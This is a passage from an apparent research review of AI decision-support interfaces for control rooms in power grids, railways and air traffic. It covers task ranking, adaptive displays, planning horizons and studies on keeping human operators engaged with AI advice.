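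InteractiveAI later became the technical foundation of AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 (IRT SystemX, *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*, 2025). According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project has built a hypervision tool and demonstrated it on simulators of power grids, railways and air traffic. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) shows a screen with a live view of the network, a history of events, notifications about risks and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. In February 2026, the project planned to integrate its components on a virtual machine at RTE that April.

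AINETUS, the open-source version of the project's grid software, currently concentrates on switching and redispatch to relieve congestion. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists "smart alarm management" among future uses, so a control room that adopted the software today would get no new help with sorting its alarms.

| Software | What it does | Evidence from operators |
|---|---|---|
| OperatorFabric | Displays and shares cards, messages and reminders | Years of use at RTE; LF Energy describes its features without measuring their effect on workload |
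| InteractiveAI | Adds AI advice in four industries | Comments on scenarios and mock-ups |
| AI4REALNET's hypervision tool | Combines AI advice, network views and performance measures in three simulated domains | Test protocols but no results in the project's report to September 2025 |

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. It covers operators' workload, trust and experience with InteractiveAI, and divides the work into two validation campaigns. The project also produced the GridOptions user study, which did not test the hypervision tool.

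This gap is common in the field. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta reviewed research on AI in control rooms and concluded that the technology was advancing quickly, but interface design still lacked consistent methods of validation with users.

### Errors in ranking and merging

A list can rank incidents in the wrong order even when every card is accurate. In the RTE team's two-area scenario, the only preventive action for an incident at 8:30 has to start by about 7:02. Suppose the list also contains an incident expected at 8:00 that the operator can prevent by switching, with a lead time of ten minutes, so the decision can wait until 7:50. A list ordered by incident time still puts the 8:00 incident first. An operator who starts at the top at 7:00 and spends three minutes on that card will be too late to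 prevent the 8:30 incident.

Ordering the list by decision deadline would solve this problem, but it could put a trivial task due in five minutes above a possible blackout with a deadline in ten. A useful ranking therefore has to account for both urgency and harm, and how to weigh them is partly a matter of judgement.

Reordering the list by hand is a partial remedy, and Marot and colleagues expect it to also help correct systematic bias in the automatic ranking. But operators can only move tasks they have noticed. Skimming 20 cards for 20 seconds each takes almost seven minutes, and the ranking was supposed to make such skimming unnecessary.

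Merging warnings can also hide a problem. If two nearby lines are both forecast to overload at 14:00, the software may treat them as one event even though one overload comes from a late repair and the other from high wind output. An operator who gets the repair finished in time might then close the task while the second line is still in danger. To prevent this, the interface could keep the task open until every original warning has cleared, but finished tasks would then fill up the list whenever a tool was slow to update.

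False agreement between tools is harder to see. In the worked example, three tools warn about line 12, which looks like strong evidence. Suppose that, on days without an overload, each tool has a 20% chance of giving a false warning. If their errors were independent, all three would give false warnings on only 0.8% of those days. But if every false warning comes from the wind forecast they share, all three would do so on 20% of them.

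The task should therefore show which inputs the tools share, and the ranking should not count three results from one forecast as three separate confirmations. This requires every supplier to record the inputs its tool used, which many utilities cannot yet reconstruct. Displaying shared inputs also gives the operator one more thing to read.

### Hidden information and failures of the interface

Any filter will sometimes hide something important, because relevance depends on the situation. Koster wants to preserve access to the underlying data, which helps operators who suspect that something is missing. Operators who don't suspect this have little reason to look, and if they regularly check all the original screens anyway, they are doing conventional supervision on top of hypervision.

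Koster describes hypervision as the central and "potentially sole" interface to the power system. Operators who lose one of 28 separate applications still have the other 27, but if they do everything through a single interface, one fault can cut them off from all 28. The applications themselves keep running, so their original screens could serve as a backup, but the company would have to maintain those screens and operators would have to practise using them.

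Marot and colleagues propose running their new platform alongside the existing control system at first and moving functions across in stages. The old system serves as a backup during the transition, but the company loses that backup if it later switches the system off.

An interface that freezes can be more dangerous than one that goes blank, because the last picture may look normal. An empty task list creates a similar problem. It may mean the grid is safe, but it may also mean that a forecast has not arrived, an application has stopped, or the range around the expected trajectory is too wide.

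One solution is to show when each application last ran and what it checked. AI4REALNET is also working on warnings about the AI itself. One of its methods predicts when an AI agent will fail, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a grid use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when limited data keep it from working fully autonomously. These indicators take up space and attention, and they can fail too. They also can't reveal a kind of problem that no application checks for, so someone has to look at the grid itself to notice it.

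### Fixed overviews and adaptive screens

A fixed overview display always shows the same information in the same place, often on a wall that the whole team can see, so experienced operators know where to look and may notice an odd pattern that no application has turned into a task. But much of the display is irrelevant to any particular problem, and operators still have to work out for themselves how the pieces of information are connected.

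An adaptive screen changes to suit the situation. Marot and colleagues suggest that the interface could use body sensors to track an operator's workload and stress, then adjust how much support it gives. InteractiveAI's design includes a module that estimates workload from physiological signals. People disagree about whether more relevant information is worth losing a layout that operators have memorized.

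*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025), a master's project with the defence company Saab, tested an adaptive filter for military radar displays. When workload was high, participants performed better, were more aware of the situation and felt more in control with the filter. When workload was low, performance and awareness were similar with and without the filter, but participants felt more in control without it.

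This suggests that filtering is most useful when there is too much to see. However, the thesis did not use a working AI. The researchers made the AI's decisions by hand, so the result shows what a filter might achieve when it works as intended, but not what happens when an AI hides the wrong object.

*When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026) recommends a more cautious approach, with limited, predictable changes that keep the layout stable and leave the operator in control. Öberg based these recommendations on interviews with eight operators in the oil and gas industry and a review of earlier research. Six designers then tried out the resulting principles in a workshop. The study did not include a working interface, so it provides evidence about what operators want and what designers can apply, but not about performance.

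The two theses are compatible. A control room could keep the overview and the position of the task list fixed, and change only what appears in the list. Operators could switch on a stronger filter when they needed it. This would avoid unexpected changes, but a busy operator might forget to turn the filter on, or leave it on after the emergency.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has been running a £400,000 project, due to end in September 2026, on how to improve its displays. NESO's *Future Operator Console* says the way information is presented tends to make control-room staff react to events instead of managing the system in advance. Early work produced five guidelines on what operators can see clearly and a proposed symbol for a substation's state and alerts.

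The project also began building a virtual-reality control room to test how well people detect and interpret alerts on a video wall. NESO hoped to start these experiments in autumn 2025 but has reported only the preparatory work. The results could show which symbols people notice fastest on a shared display. To find out whether a task list works better than a fixed overview, researchers would need to have operators handle the same events with each.

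## How should an interface connect day-ahead, intraday and real-time decisions?

An interface that connects day-ahead, intraday and real-time work would let operators build on what they already know about an overload instead of starting again each time it reappears. Researchers at TenneT and Delft University of Technology have designed one for power grids but have not yet tested it with operators. In 2008, Swedish railway dispatchers began using a simpler system in which they keep editing a single traffic plan until the trains run.

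### An overload missing from the forecast

Koster and colleagues based their design on a trade-off they saw in TenneT's control room, where forecasts become more certain as an event approaches but operators have less time to respond. They conclude that no single way of working with AI suits every time horizon. An operator can explore several possible futures a day ahead but needs a workable plan when only ten minutes remain.

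Koster's thesis describes fieldwork over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, in which he observed eight operators and spoke with four of them. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours, with no explanation of the predicted problems.

In one incident, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator held off and looked for a backup plan, but at 120% he had to act. He simulated two switching options, but neither relieved the overload enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. He therefore isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the area without its usual backup. He then arranged redispatch with two producers as a lasting solution. While waiting for it to take effect, he found that the overload was caused by a plant that was producing 70 megawatts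 after declaring zero output.

The incident shows that uncertainty is not always low in real time. The operator knew the exact load but not the reason for it, so he could not tell how long the problem would last. He also had to work simultaneously on one fix for the next few minutes and another for the next few hours.

The fieldwork covered one working day in one control room. It illustrates how time and uncertainty change, which few people would dispute, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that each horizon needs its own style of interaction. That claim is a design judgement that still needs testing.

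### The Joint Control Framework

Koster and colleagues use the Joint Control Framework to describe their proposed interactions. Researchers also used this framework to chart how operators worked with GridOptions. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) introduced it in *A framework for describing interaction*. The framework divides the work of controlling a process into six levels, from handling equipment to deciding what kind of situation the operator is facing.

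| Level | What it concerns | Example on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | The forecasts differ because of the weather |
| 5. Goals | What the operator wants to achieve | Prevent overloads and have a backup plan |
| 4. Values | Performance and trade-offs | Accept more switching to get lower loading |
| 3. Generic | Plans that can be reused | A familiar way to rearrange a substation |
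| 2. Implementation | A specific plan and its practical limits | Switch at 13:00, once the repair crew has left |
| 1. Physical | Equipment and its condition | A breaker is open |

The top two levels concern why someone acts, the middle two what they do, and the bottom two how they do it. An action's level depends on what it controls. For example, Lundberg and Johansson would put a lever that sets an object's speed at level 1, but one that sets the balance between two goals at level 4.

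A chart called the Score then places each step on a timeline. It marks when the person or the machine perceives something, makes a decision or acts. Koster and colleagues also mark when the AI presents information or makes a suggestion. The chart can show, for instance, that an operator would have to control two processes at once.

An operator who studies a plan for ten minutes and one who accepts it at a glance each get one decision mark, so the marks can't show how much thought went into a decision. A design can therefore formally assign every decision to the operator and still produce passive supervision.

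### One pattern for each horizon

Koster and colleagues propose three patterns of interaction, each a scenario for a future tool in which an AI optimiser searches for switching plans.

The real-time pattern begins when a piece of equipment fails unexpectedly. The AI detects the failure and the resulting breach of safety limits, and warns the operator that the problem is urgent. The operator looks at existing plans, which assume the loss of one element. Since that loss has now happened, the operator also wants to know whether the grid could survive a second one. They ask the AI for a study limited to the affected region and to less than five minutes of computing. The AI shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one plan.

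In the intraday pattern, the AI warns of congestion several hours ahead. The operator reviews the available plans and sees that most of the effective ones arrange one substation the same way. The operator fixes that arrangement and asks the AI to find the best arrangement for a second substation. Some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both substations and requests another search. This produces a staggered plan, with a first step for the expected conditions and further steps in case they get worse. Once the operator adopts the plan, the AI recalculates with each new forecast and alerts the operator if the plan stops being effective.

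The day-ahead pattern starts with four forecasts that all show congestion, but in different places and with different severity. The operator recognises that the weather explains the differences and chooses two forecasts to study. The AI finds a family of plans for each, and the operator has it test each family against the other forecast to see whether any plan works for both. If the plans overlap, another search can turn them into a staggered plan that covers both forecasts. The operator then waits and monitors the plan, because conditions may still change.

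Koster and colleagues mark every decision as the operator's, with three in the real-time pattern and four each in the intraday and day-ahead patterns. The AI calculates, presents and suggests. This gives the operator a real part in building the plan, but it takes effort. The intraday and day-ahead patterns each contain 11 operator steps for a single congestion problem, so three problems would require 33.

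The patterns also depend on one another. The operator in the real-time pattern can act quickly partly because some plans already exist. If nobody has prepared for that failure, the operator has to rely entirely on the five-minute search, which uses up five of the minutes left before the last time to decide.

Koster's thesis identifies the period from one to four hours ahead as understudied, even though most joint decisions may belong there. Forecasts are fairly reliable by then and several options are still open, so the operator has to choose which steps to commit to and which to keep in reserve. Another gap is that the patterns focus on switching and leave out redispatch and changes to planned maintenance, although redispatch was the lasting solution in the incident Koster observed. Moving a repair to another day could prevent some overloads entirely, but only if someone proposes it early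 enough.

### Following one overload through the prototype

The prototype is a mock-up based on GridOptions. A timeline runs from the present to 48 hours ahead, and forecast problems move along it towards real time. Three panels share this timeline:

- The top panel shows when the forecast puts parts of the grid over their limits or close to them.
- The middle panel holds strategies that the operator has pinned, with indicators of how well each would work.
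- The bottom panel, the iteration manager, lists the optimisations and shows which ones build on earlier results.

Each plan and optimisation appears directly below the congestion it addresses, so the operator doesn't have to match them up.

Suppose that at 15:00 on Monday the timeline shows congestion at 14:00 on Tuesday. In one forecast, a northern line reaches 112% of its limit, and in another, a southern line reaches 108%. The operator requests an optimisation for each. The first result is to switch at Alder substation, which would lower the northern line by 13 percentage points but would not relieve the southern one. The second is to switch at Birch, which would lower the southern line by 10 points and the northern line by 6.

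Neither action is enough on its own for both forecasts, but together they would bring the northern line down to 93% in the first forecast and the southern line to 98% in the second. The operator pins the combination and does nothing else that day. By Tuesday morning, both forecasts show only the northern line at risk.

| Forecast made at | Northern line with no action | After switching at Alder | After switching at both | What the operator does |
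|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | 112% | 99% | 93% | Pins both actions and waits |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 109% | 96% | 90% | Schedules Alder for 13:00 and keeps Birch in reserve |
| Tuesday 11:00 | 114% | 101% | 95% | Adds Birch to the schedule |

At 11:00, the indicator beside the plan shows that Alder alone is no longer enough. The operator already has a second step, so doesn't need to search again. If a transformer then failed at 13:40, the operator would switch to the real-time pattern and request a short study of the area around the transformer.

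In the thesis version, the operator can also move back along the timeline to compare earlier forecasts. In this example, they would see the forecast for the northern line change from 112% to 109% and then to 114%. An operator who saw only the latest figure would know that the plan needed a second step, but not that the forecast was still changing.

### Does the prototype reduce the operator's load?

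Three features should reduce the operator's load. The operator can shrink a pinned plan to a few indicators and unfold it only when something changes. Each optimisation covers one congestion event instead of the whole 48 hours. The system also automatically rechecks every open plan against every new forecast, so the operator doesn't have to.

But each iteration creates more results to compare. If three congestion events each needed one initial optimisation and two further ones, and each optimisation returned five options, the operator would have 45 options to consider. In the thesis design, the system also runs a new baseline optimisation whenever a forecast arrives. With a forecast every one to three hours, that adds 8 to 24 reports a day to any the operator requests.

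This conflicts with the fixed shortlist in the first version of GridOptions, which spared operators from learning new plans every day. The prototype instead runs new searches often. Limiting each search to a few substations should make it faster and its results easier to understand, but operators still have to judge plans they have never used.

The iteration manager keeps the results in order but doesn't reduce their number. The interface could hide unpinned results from old forecasts, but the operator would then lose some of the history that shows when a forecast is unstable.

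Lundberg and Johansson describe a similar problem in air traffic control. A tool that detects possible conflicts between aircraft in advance adds a window showing how near each conflict is, but all the earlier displays remain, so controllers have to decide which source to consult when time is short. A congestion timeline could have the same effect if operators used it alongside their existing forecast, maintenance and market screens.

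Neither the paper nor the thesis reports a test with operators. Koster explains that staff shortages made it hard to schedule one, and that many of the functions did not exist yet. He instead showed mock-ups to two experts in separate one-hour sessions, a control-room researcher at TenneT and the lead engineer for the optimisation tool.

The engineer and the researcher both liked being able to follow a plan's effect over time, which the engineer compared to watching rain clouds on a weather radar. The researcher found the panel for managing optimisation reports unclear and thought it drew attention to something that didn't directly help with decisions. That panel became the iteration manager in the later paper. The engineer questioned how much operators should steer the search, since a good optimiser should ideally need no further help once someone has set its limits.

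The engineer's objection is reasonable if the optimiser has all the relevant information. In Koster's incident, it would have had no data on the undeclared 70 megawatts. Steering is most useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, and may otherwise be unnecessary work. The two reviews can't show how often each case occurs. They suggest that the design is feasible, but both reviewers were involved in developing TenneT's future control room, and neither used the interface under pressure.

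### Control by re-planning on Swedish railways

Swedish research on train traffic control started from a problem much like the one at TenneT. Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004), in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, found that train dispatchers often had to use many separate information systems and usually lacked a complete picture of the traffic. Kauppi, Wikström and colleagues (2006), in *Future train traffic control*, added that dispatchers had little support for preventing problems and mostly solved them as they occurred, which often led to unnecessarily long delays.

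The researchers proposed control by re-planning, in which dispatchers keep a traffic plan up to date and automation carries it out. *Future Train Traffic Control*, a thesis on the project, contrasts this with control by exception, in which dispatchers step in when something goes wrong.

The resulting system, STEG, displays the plan as a graph with time on one axis and distance along the railway on the other. Each train is a line. Where two lines cross on a single-track section, the trains would meet where neither can pass. The dispatcher resolves the conflict by dragging a line so that the trains meet at a station. The system then calculates the effects on all the trains in view, as Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*. Dispatchers can plan track maintenance in the same graph.

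For example, a dispatcher might move a meeting point because one train is ten minutes late. The graph could then show that the second train would run into a maintenance period an hour later. The dispatcher can deal with this at once, on the same display, instead of discovering it when the train arrives.

Uppsala University's *STEG* page describes the field trial. The system began operating in April 2008 at the control centre in Norrköping, on part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden. The researchers evaluated it in May, made changes, and evaluated a second test period in November and December. The centre then kept the system in continuous operation. The evaluation included observations, interviews, diaries and logs of control tasks.

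*Future Train Traffic Control* reports that users were satisfied with STEG. This is better evidence than any yet available for the grid prototype, because dispatchers used STEG to run real trains. But people can like a system that doesn't reduce delays or workload, and Uppsala University's account gives no figures for either.

Later experience at Boden, in northern Sweden, was more mixed. STEG has a module that sends the dispatcher's plan directly to the traffic control system. SHK's *Summary and safety recommendations* (2017), from Sweden's accident investigation authority, found that dispatchers there did not use the module regularly, and some never used it. Without it, a dispatcher has to update the plan and carry out the changes separately, so the plan could easily fall behind the real traffic during a busy period. A grid interface would face the same risk if operators had to copy their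 chosen actions into another system.

A dispatcher with a shared plan still has to decide which changes to make. *Slutrapport studien Malmbanan FLOAT* (2017) examined traffic on the Malmbanan, a railway in northern Sweden, using data from 2014 and 2015. Trains very often deviated from the timetable, which created extra work for dispatchers. Discussions with staff at Boden suggested a considerable need for basic decision support. The project also tested software that chooses train times, tracks and the order of trains to minimise delays, so combining re-planning with AI advice is a plausible next step.

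The main lesson for power grids is that people and automation can work from the same plan. The dispatcher edits the plan, immediately sees the consequences, and lets automation execute it. An action planned for two o'clock then runs at two o'clock without anyone having to translate it for another tool.

The grid is harder to represent this way. A railway graph can show a conflict as two crossing lines, but on the grid, switching at one substation changes flows across a network, and operators also need to assess possible failures. *The GMOC Model*, a thesis on the design approach behind STEG, favours showing a process's full complexity over hiding it. That may work well for a stretch of railway, but on a grid with several weather forecasts and dozens of possible plans, it could bring back the overload the interface is supposed to relieve.

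### How air traffic control divides the horizons

Air traffic managers usually call planning in the days before a flight "pre-tactical" and decisions on the day itself "tactical". This resembles the split between day-ahead and intraday work on a power grid, but air traffic control also divides the tactical work among several people.

Supervisors split and merge sectors, and controllers handle the aircraft within them. Splitting a busy sector gives each controller fewer aircraft but requires more controllers. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors make these decisions without an integrated support system and must gather information from several platforms. Bad weather or the sudden activation of military airspace can reduce a sector's capacity and disrupt the plan.

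Many air traffic control centres also assign two controllers to a sector. A planning controller arranges how aircraft will enter and leave it, while an executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. They sit side by side and see the same traffic. A control room can therefore assign different time horizons to different staff without putting them in separate rooms or giving them unrelated displays.

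Each role still needs information at a different level. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a design for highly automated air traffic management, in which the automation contacts people at a suitable moment with information that matches their responsibilities. Under that principle, a supervisor might learn that a sector will exceed its capacity at 15:00, while a controller would see which two aircraft are getting too close. On a grid, a planner would see several possible congestion patterns, and a real-time operator would see one overloaded line. This is only a design concept, and it relies on the software to recognise a suitable moment.

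### Should one person cover every horizon?

TenneT's control room divides work mainly by area and difficulty. Regional operators look after their part of the grid, coordinate maintenance and solve simpler problems. The senior operator oversees the whole grid and handles serious congestion and longer-term strategy. The same person may therefore have to plan for tomorrow and respond to an overload now.

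Someone who has followed an overload since the previous day knows which forecasts disagreed, which plans failed and how much margin the chosen plan has. They can use that knowledge when conditions change.

The drawback is that urgent work can displace planning. Koster found that operators dealing with congestion concentrated on it completely, and sometimes watched only the bar charts of grid load. Information about longer-term problems was unhelpful at such times. Even when the schedule leaves plenty of time for day-ahead planning, it may be delayed if the only planner spends the afternoon on emergencies. If planning slips from 14:00 to 20:00, it may be too late to move the next morning's repair.

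A separate planner would protect that time but would add a handover. Koster observed that operators treat each problem as an open case and follow it until they resolve it. They sometimes use notepads but keep much of the case history in their heads. Operators also draw on handover notes, informal reminders and a sense of how confident their colleagues are. A list of scheduled actions would preserve little of this information.

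Suppose the planner leaves an instruction to switch at Alder at 13:00. The plan works only if a nearby repair finishes by noon, and the planner rejected an alternative because it would overload a transformer. If the next operator receives only the instruction, they may carry it out even though the repair is late, or replace it with the rejected alternative.

Koster suggests that an interface could use its log of plans and decisions to brief the next shift. A log of actions would show that the planner rejected the alternative, but not necessarily why. The most useful additions would be the conditions the plan depends on, the reasons for rejecting other options, and when someone should reconsider the plan. Software could monitor some of those conditions, such as whether the repair has finished. But writing all this down takes time, and operators are likely to skip it when they are busiest.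 Koster was present for a change of crew but did not measure how much information was lost.

None of these studies compared one person covering every horizon with a team that divides them. A separate planner makes most sense where urgent work regularly displaces planning, while a quiet control room may gain more from having one person cover every horizon. A company could also rotate the roles, so that the person who plans Tuesday's operation on Monday is on duty when the plan takes effect. That would keep much of the planner's knowledge in the room, but only until their shift ends.

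## How can operators keep making decisions instead of approving them?

Designers can keep operators involved by changing what an AI tool shows, when it shows it, or which decisions it leaves to people. In experiments, some of these changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but most participants were members of the public, and the professionals worked in medicine rather than in control rooms. Anything that engages operators also takes some of their attention, so these measures suit some decisions much better than others.

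### Evidence instead of an answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares an adviser who always states an answer and then defends it with one who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls software that works like the second adviser evaluative AI.

The tool first sets aside unlikely options. The person then chooses one of the rest to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and can compare it with any other option before deciding. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a patch of skin that could have any of seven conditions. The tool narrows these to three, then shows that the patch's colour and location support one type of cancer while its shape and itchiness count against it. A grid operator could ask about switching at a substation and learn that it would relieve an overload but depend on a repair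 finishing by noon.

Offering operators more options isn't enough. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the trainees who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all the possible diagnoses did little better.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of evaluative AI. It only partly fits that description, because the software chooses the plans and operators can't ask it to assess a plan of their own. The eight TenneT operators who tested it couldn't compare it with a version that recommends a single plan.

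*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of supporting decisions with AI. In the study, 302 members of the public judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

| Result | Prediction with evidence | Evidence on every option |
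|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the experiment's error rate, these percentages imply 46 mistakes of the two kinds per 100 decisions with predictions and 39 without. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, there would be 23 with predictions and 27 without. Withholding the prediction would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a switching plan, because an operator who rejects a good plan can often find another, while a bad plan may overload a second line.

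Evidence can also mislead. For one house, it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and every participant chose that price.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a larger slowdown. In their experiment, 290 members of the public judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a simple recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted that a theme was present, a change that a control room would miss if it measured only accuracy. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people who had no AI.

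The largest test with professionals gives less support to indirect advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 critical care doctors to treat hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
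|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced results significantly different from those of unaided doctors. The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The trial doesn't show that a recommendation helps, but it counts against the idea that professionals always think harder when advice is less direct. Doctors who received a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. Some doctors who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

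This was not a full test of evaluative AI, because the software chose which treatments to list. But it suggests that a single recommendation can prompt professionals to think, if they have the time and knowledge to improve on it. These doctors typically took less than two minutes per case, but they had no other patients to watch.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Another approach is to delay the AI's recommendation. A task card could hide the AI's plan until the operator has entered the probable cause of an overload and a preferred action. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they require people to think about a problem before they can accept an answer. The delay is meant to keep operators from interpreting everything they see afterwards in light of the AI's answer.

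*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion. The final analysis included 199 members of the public, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these groups with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

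When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its answer straight away agreed with it 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to performance. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer a written judgement to a short delay.

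Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that clinicians reading medical images relied less on wrong AI advice if they made their own assessment first. But according to Le and colleagues, medical professionals who assess first also make less use of AI advice when it is more accurate than they are.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement. The advice influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Every expert followed the same sequence, so the study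 can't show whether recording a judgement just before seeing the advice would have protected them from wrong advice.

Operators can also become anchored to their first judgement. Someone who has written that a late repair caused an overload may dismiss evidence that high wind output caused it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before they see AI advice. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on AI or reinforces a mistaken estimate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to improve people's use of AI, found mixed results.

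The extra step matters most when time is short. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice before answering than when they had to answer first. Changing the type of cognitive forcing may not help much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in mental load between the types it compared during AI-assisted writing.

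### Setting limits and seeing them

Operators can also shape a plan before the AI calculates it. In the design by Koster and colleagues, for example, the operator fixes one substation and the software optimises the rest. If three substations each have five possible arrangements, fixing one reduces the number of combinations from 125 to 25. The search is faster, and the operator knows why part of the plan looks the way it does.

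The drawback is that the best plan may be among the other 100. An operator who always fixes the same substation out of habit would never find out. The software could also run an unrestricted search and show how much worse the best restricted plan is, such as three percentage points more loading. That adds one figure to read, while a full second set of plans would bring back much of the work the restriction saved. TenneT's operators have not yet tested this way of working, so its effect on their attention is unknown.

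Ecological interface design shows operators the system's own limits. Any action within those limits is safe, whether a person or an AI proposes it. Mussi and colleagues call this area a "safe envelope".

In a simplified example, a line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Half the output of power station A flows through it, along with 30% of the output of station B. The safe combinations are those for which:

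0.5 × A + 0.3 × B ≤ 100

If A produces 120 MW and B produces 100, the line carries 90. The display could shade all the safe combinations and mark the present one with a dot. If an AI recommended raising A to 150 MW, the new dot would fall outside the shaded area, because the line would carry 105. The operator could also see that lowering B to 80 would make the plan work by bringing the flow down to 99.

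This helps the operator check and improve a plan without having to follow the AI's reasoning. But a real grid has far more limits than a two-axis display can show, including those that would apply after each possible failure. Switching is also harder to draw than changes in generation, because a connection is either open or closed. And a display that uses the same line limits as the AI will repeat any error in them, just as a simulator that uses the AI's forecast will repeat the forecast's errors.

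Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, write that ecological design aims to support both routine and unexpected situations while reducing mental load. Neither they nor Mussi and colleagues report an experiment that tests whether it does this for control-room operators. Reading an unfamiliar diagram also takes effort, so operators would need to learn it before an emergency.

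### Questions, feedback and practice

*The supportive AI framework* (Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger, 2025) argues that, as well as recommending actions, AI should support how people decide, learn, develop trust and stay motivated. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) suggests how each of the framework's four modes of support could work in network control.

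| Mode | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Provides information or explanations | Marks emerging bottlenecks |
| Exploration | Lets the operator test ideas | Compares two decisions in a simulated network |
| Animation | Prompts the operator to reflect | Asks which signs led the operator to expect an outcome |
| Mirroring | Shows operators their own habits | Shows whether their predictions tend to be too optimistic |

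The first two modes can help during a decision, while the others often work better afterwards. A question about the operator's reasoning is useful during a quiet planning session but is another interruption during an alarm flood. If the same question appears twenty times a shift, operators will probably learn to dismiss it.

Mirroring could reveal habits that operators can't easily notice. Hamouche and colleagues suggest replaying an incident to show the operator where they looked and which signs they missed. Some operators may see this as surveillance, especially if managers receive the results. Feeling watched isn't always harmful. One doctor in the sepsis experiment reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But a tool that makes operators feel judged all day could make them overly cautious. The four modes are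 still a design proposal, and AI4REALNET plans to evaluate tools based on them.

Feedback on past decisions is one of the less demanding measures, because operators can review it when they have time. It can also show them whether a preventive action was needed. If an operator switches a line at noon and no overload occurs at two o'clock, the switching may have prevented an overload, or the forecast may have been wrong. The software could rerun the afternoon without the switching to show whether the overload would have occurred.

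But a poor decision can still have a good result. If an operator ignores a 30% chance of a serious overload, seven times out of ten no such overload will occur. Feedback should therefore show the forecast available at the time as well as what happened. Otherwise it could encourage outcome bias, which Marot and colleagues define as judging a decision by its result rather than by how it was made.

Simulator practice lets operators face rare failures without endangering the grid. Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving to prevent skill loss, but they don't test how much operators need. Since airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to navigate, practice should probably focus on diagnosis and planning. Exercises could also include plausible but wrong AI recommendations, which operators may see too rarely at work to learn to recognise.

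### Adjusting the level of automation

Adjustable automation lets a control room vary how much the software does as conditions change. Mussi and colleagues describe levels of automation for a tool that splits and merges airspace sectors. At the lower levels, the supervisor evaluates and adjusts the AI's recommendations. At a middle level, the AI acts once a person consents. At the highest level, it acts alone and the supervisor can only revise the result afterwards.

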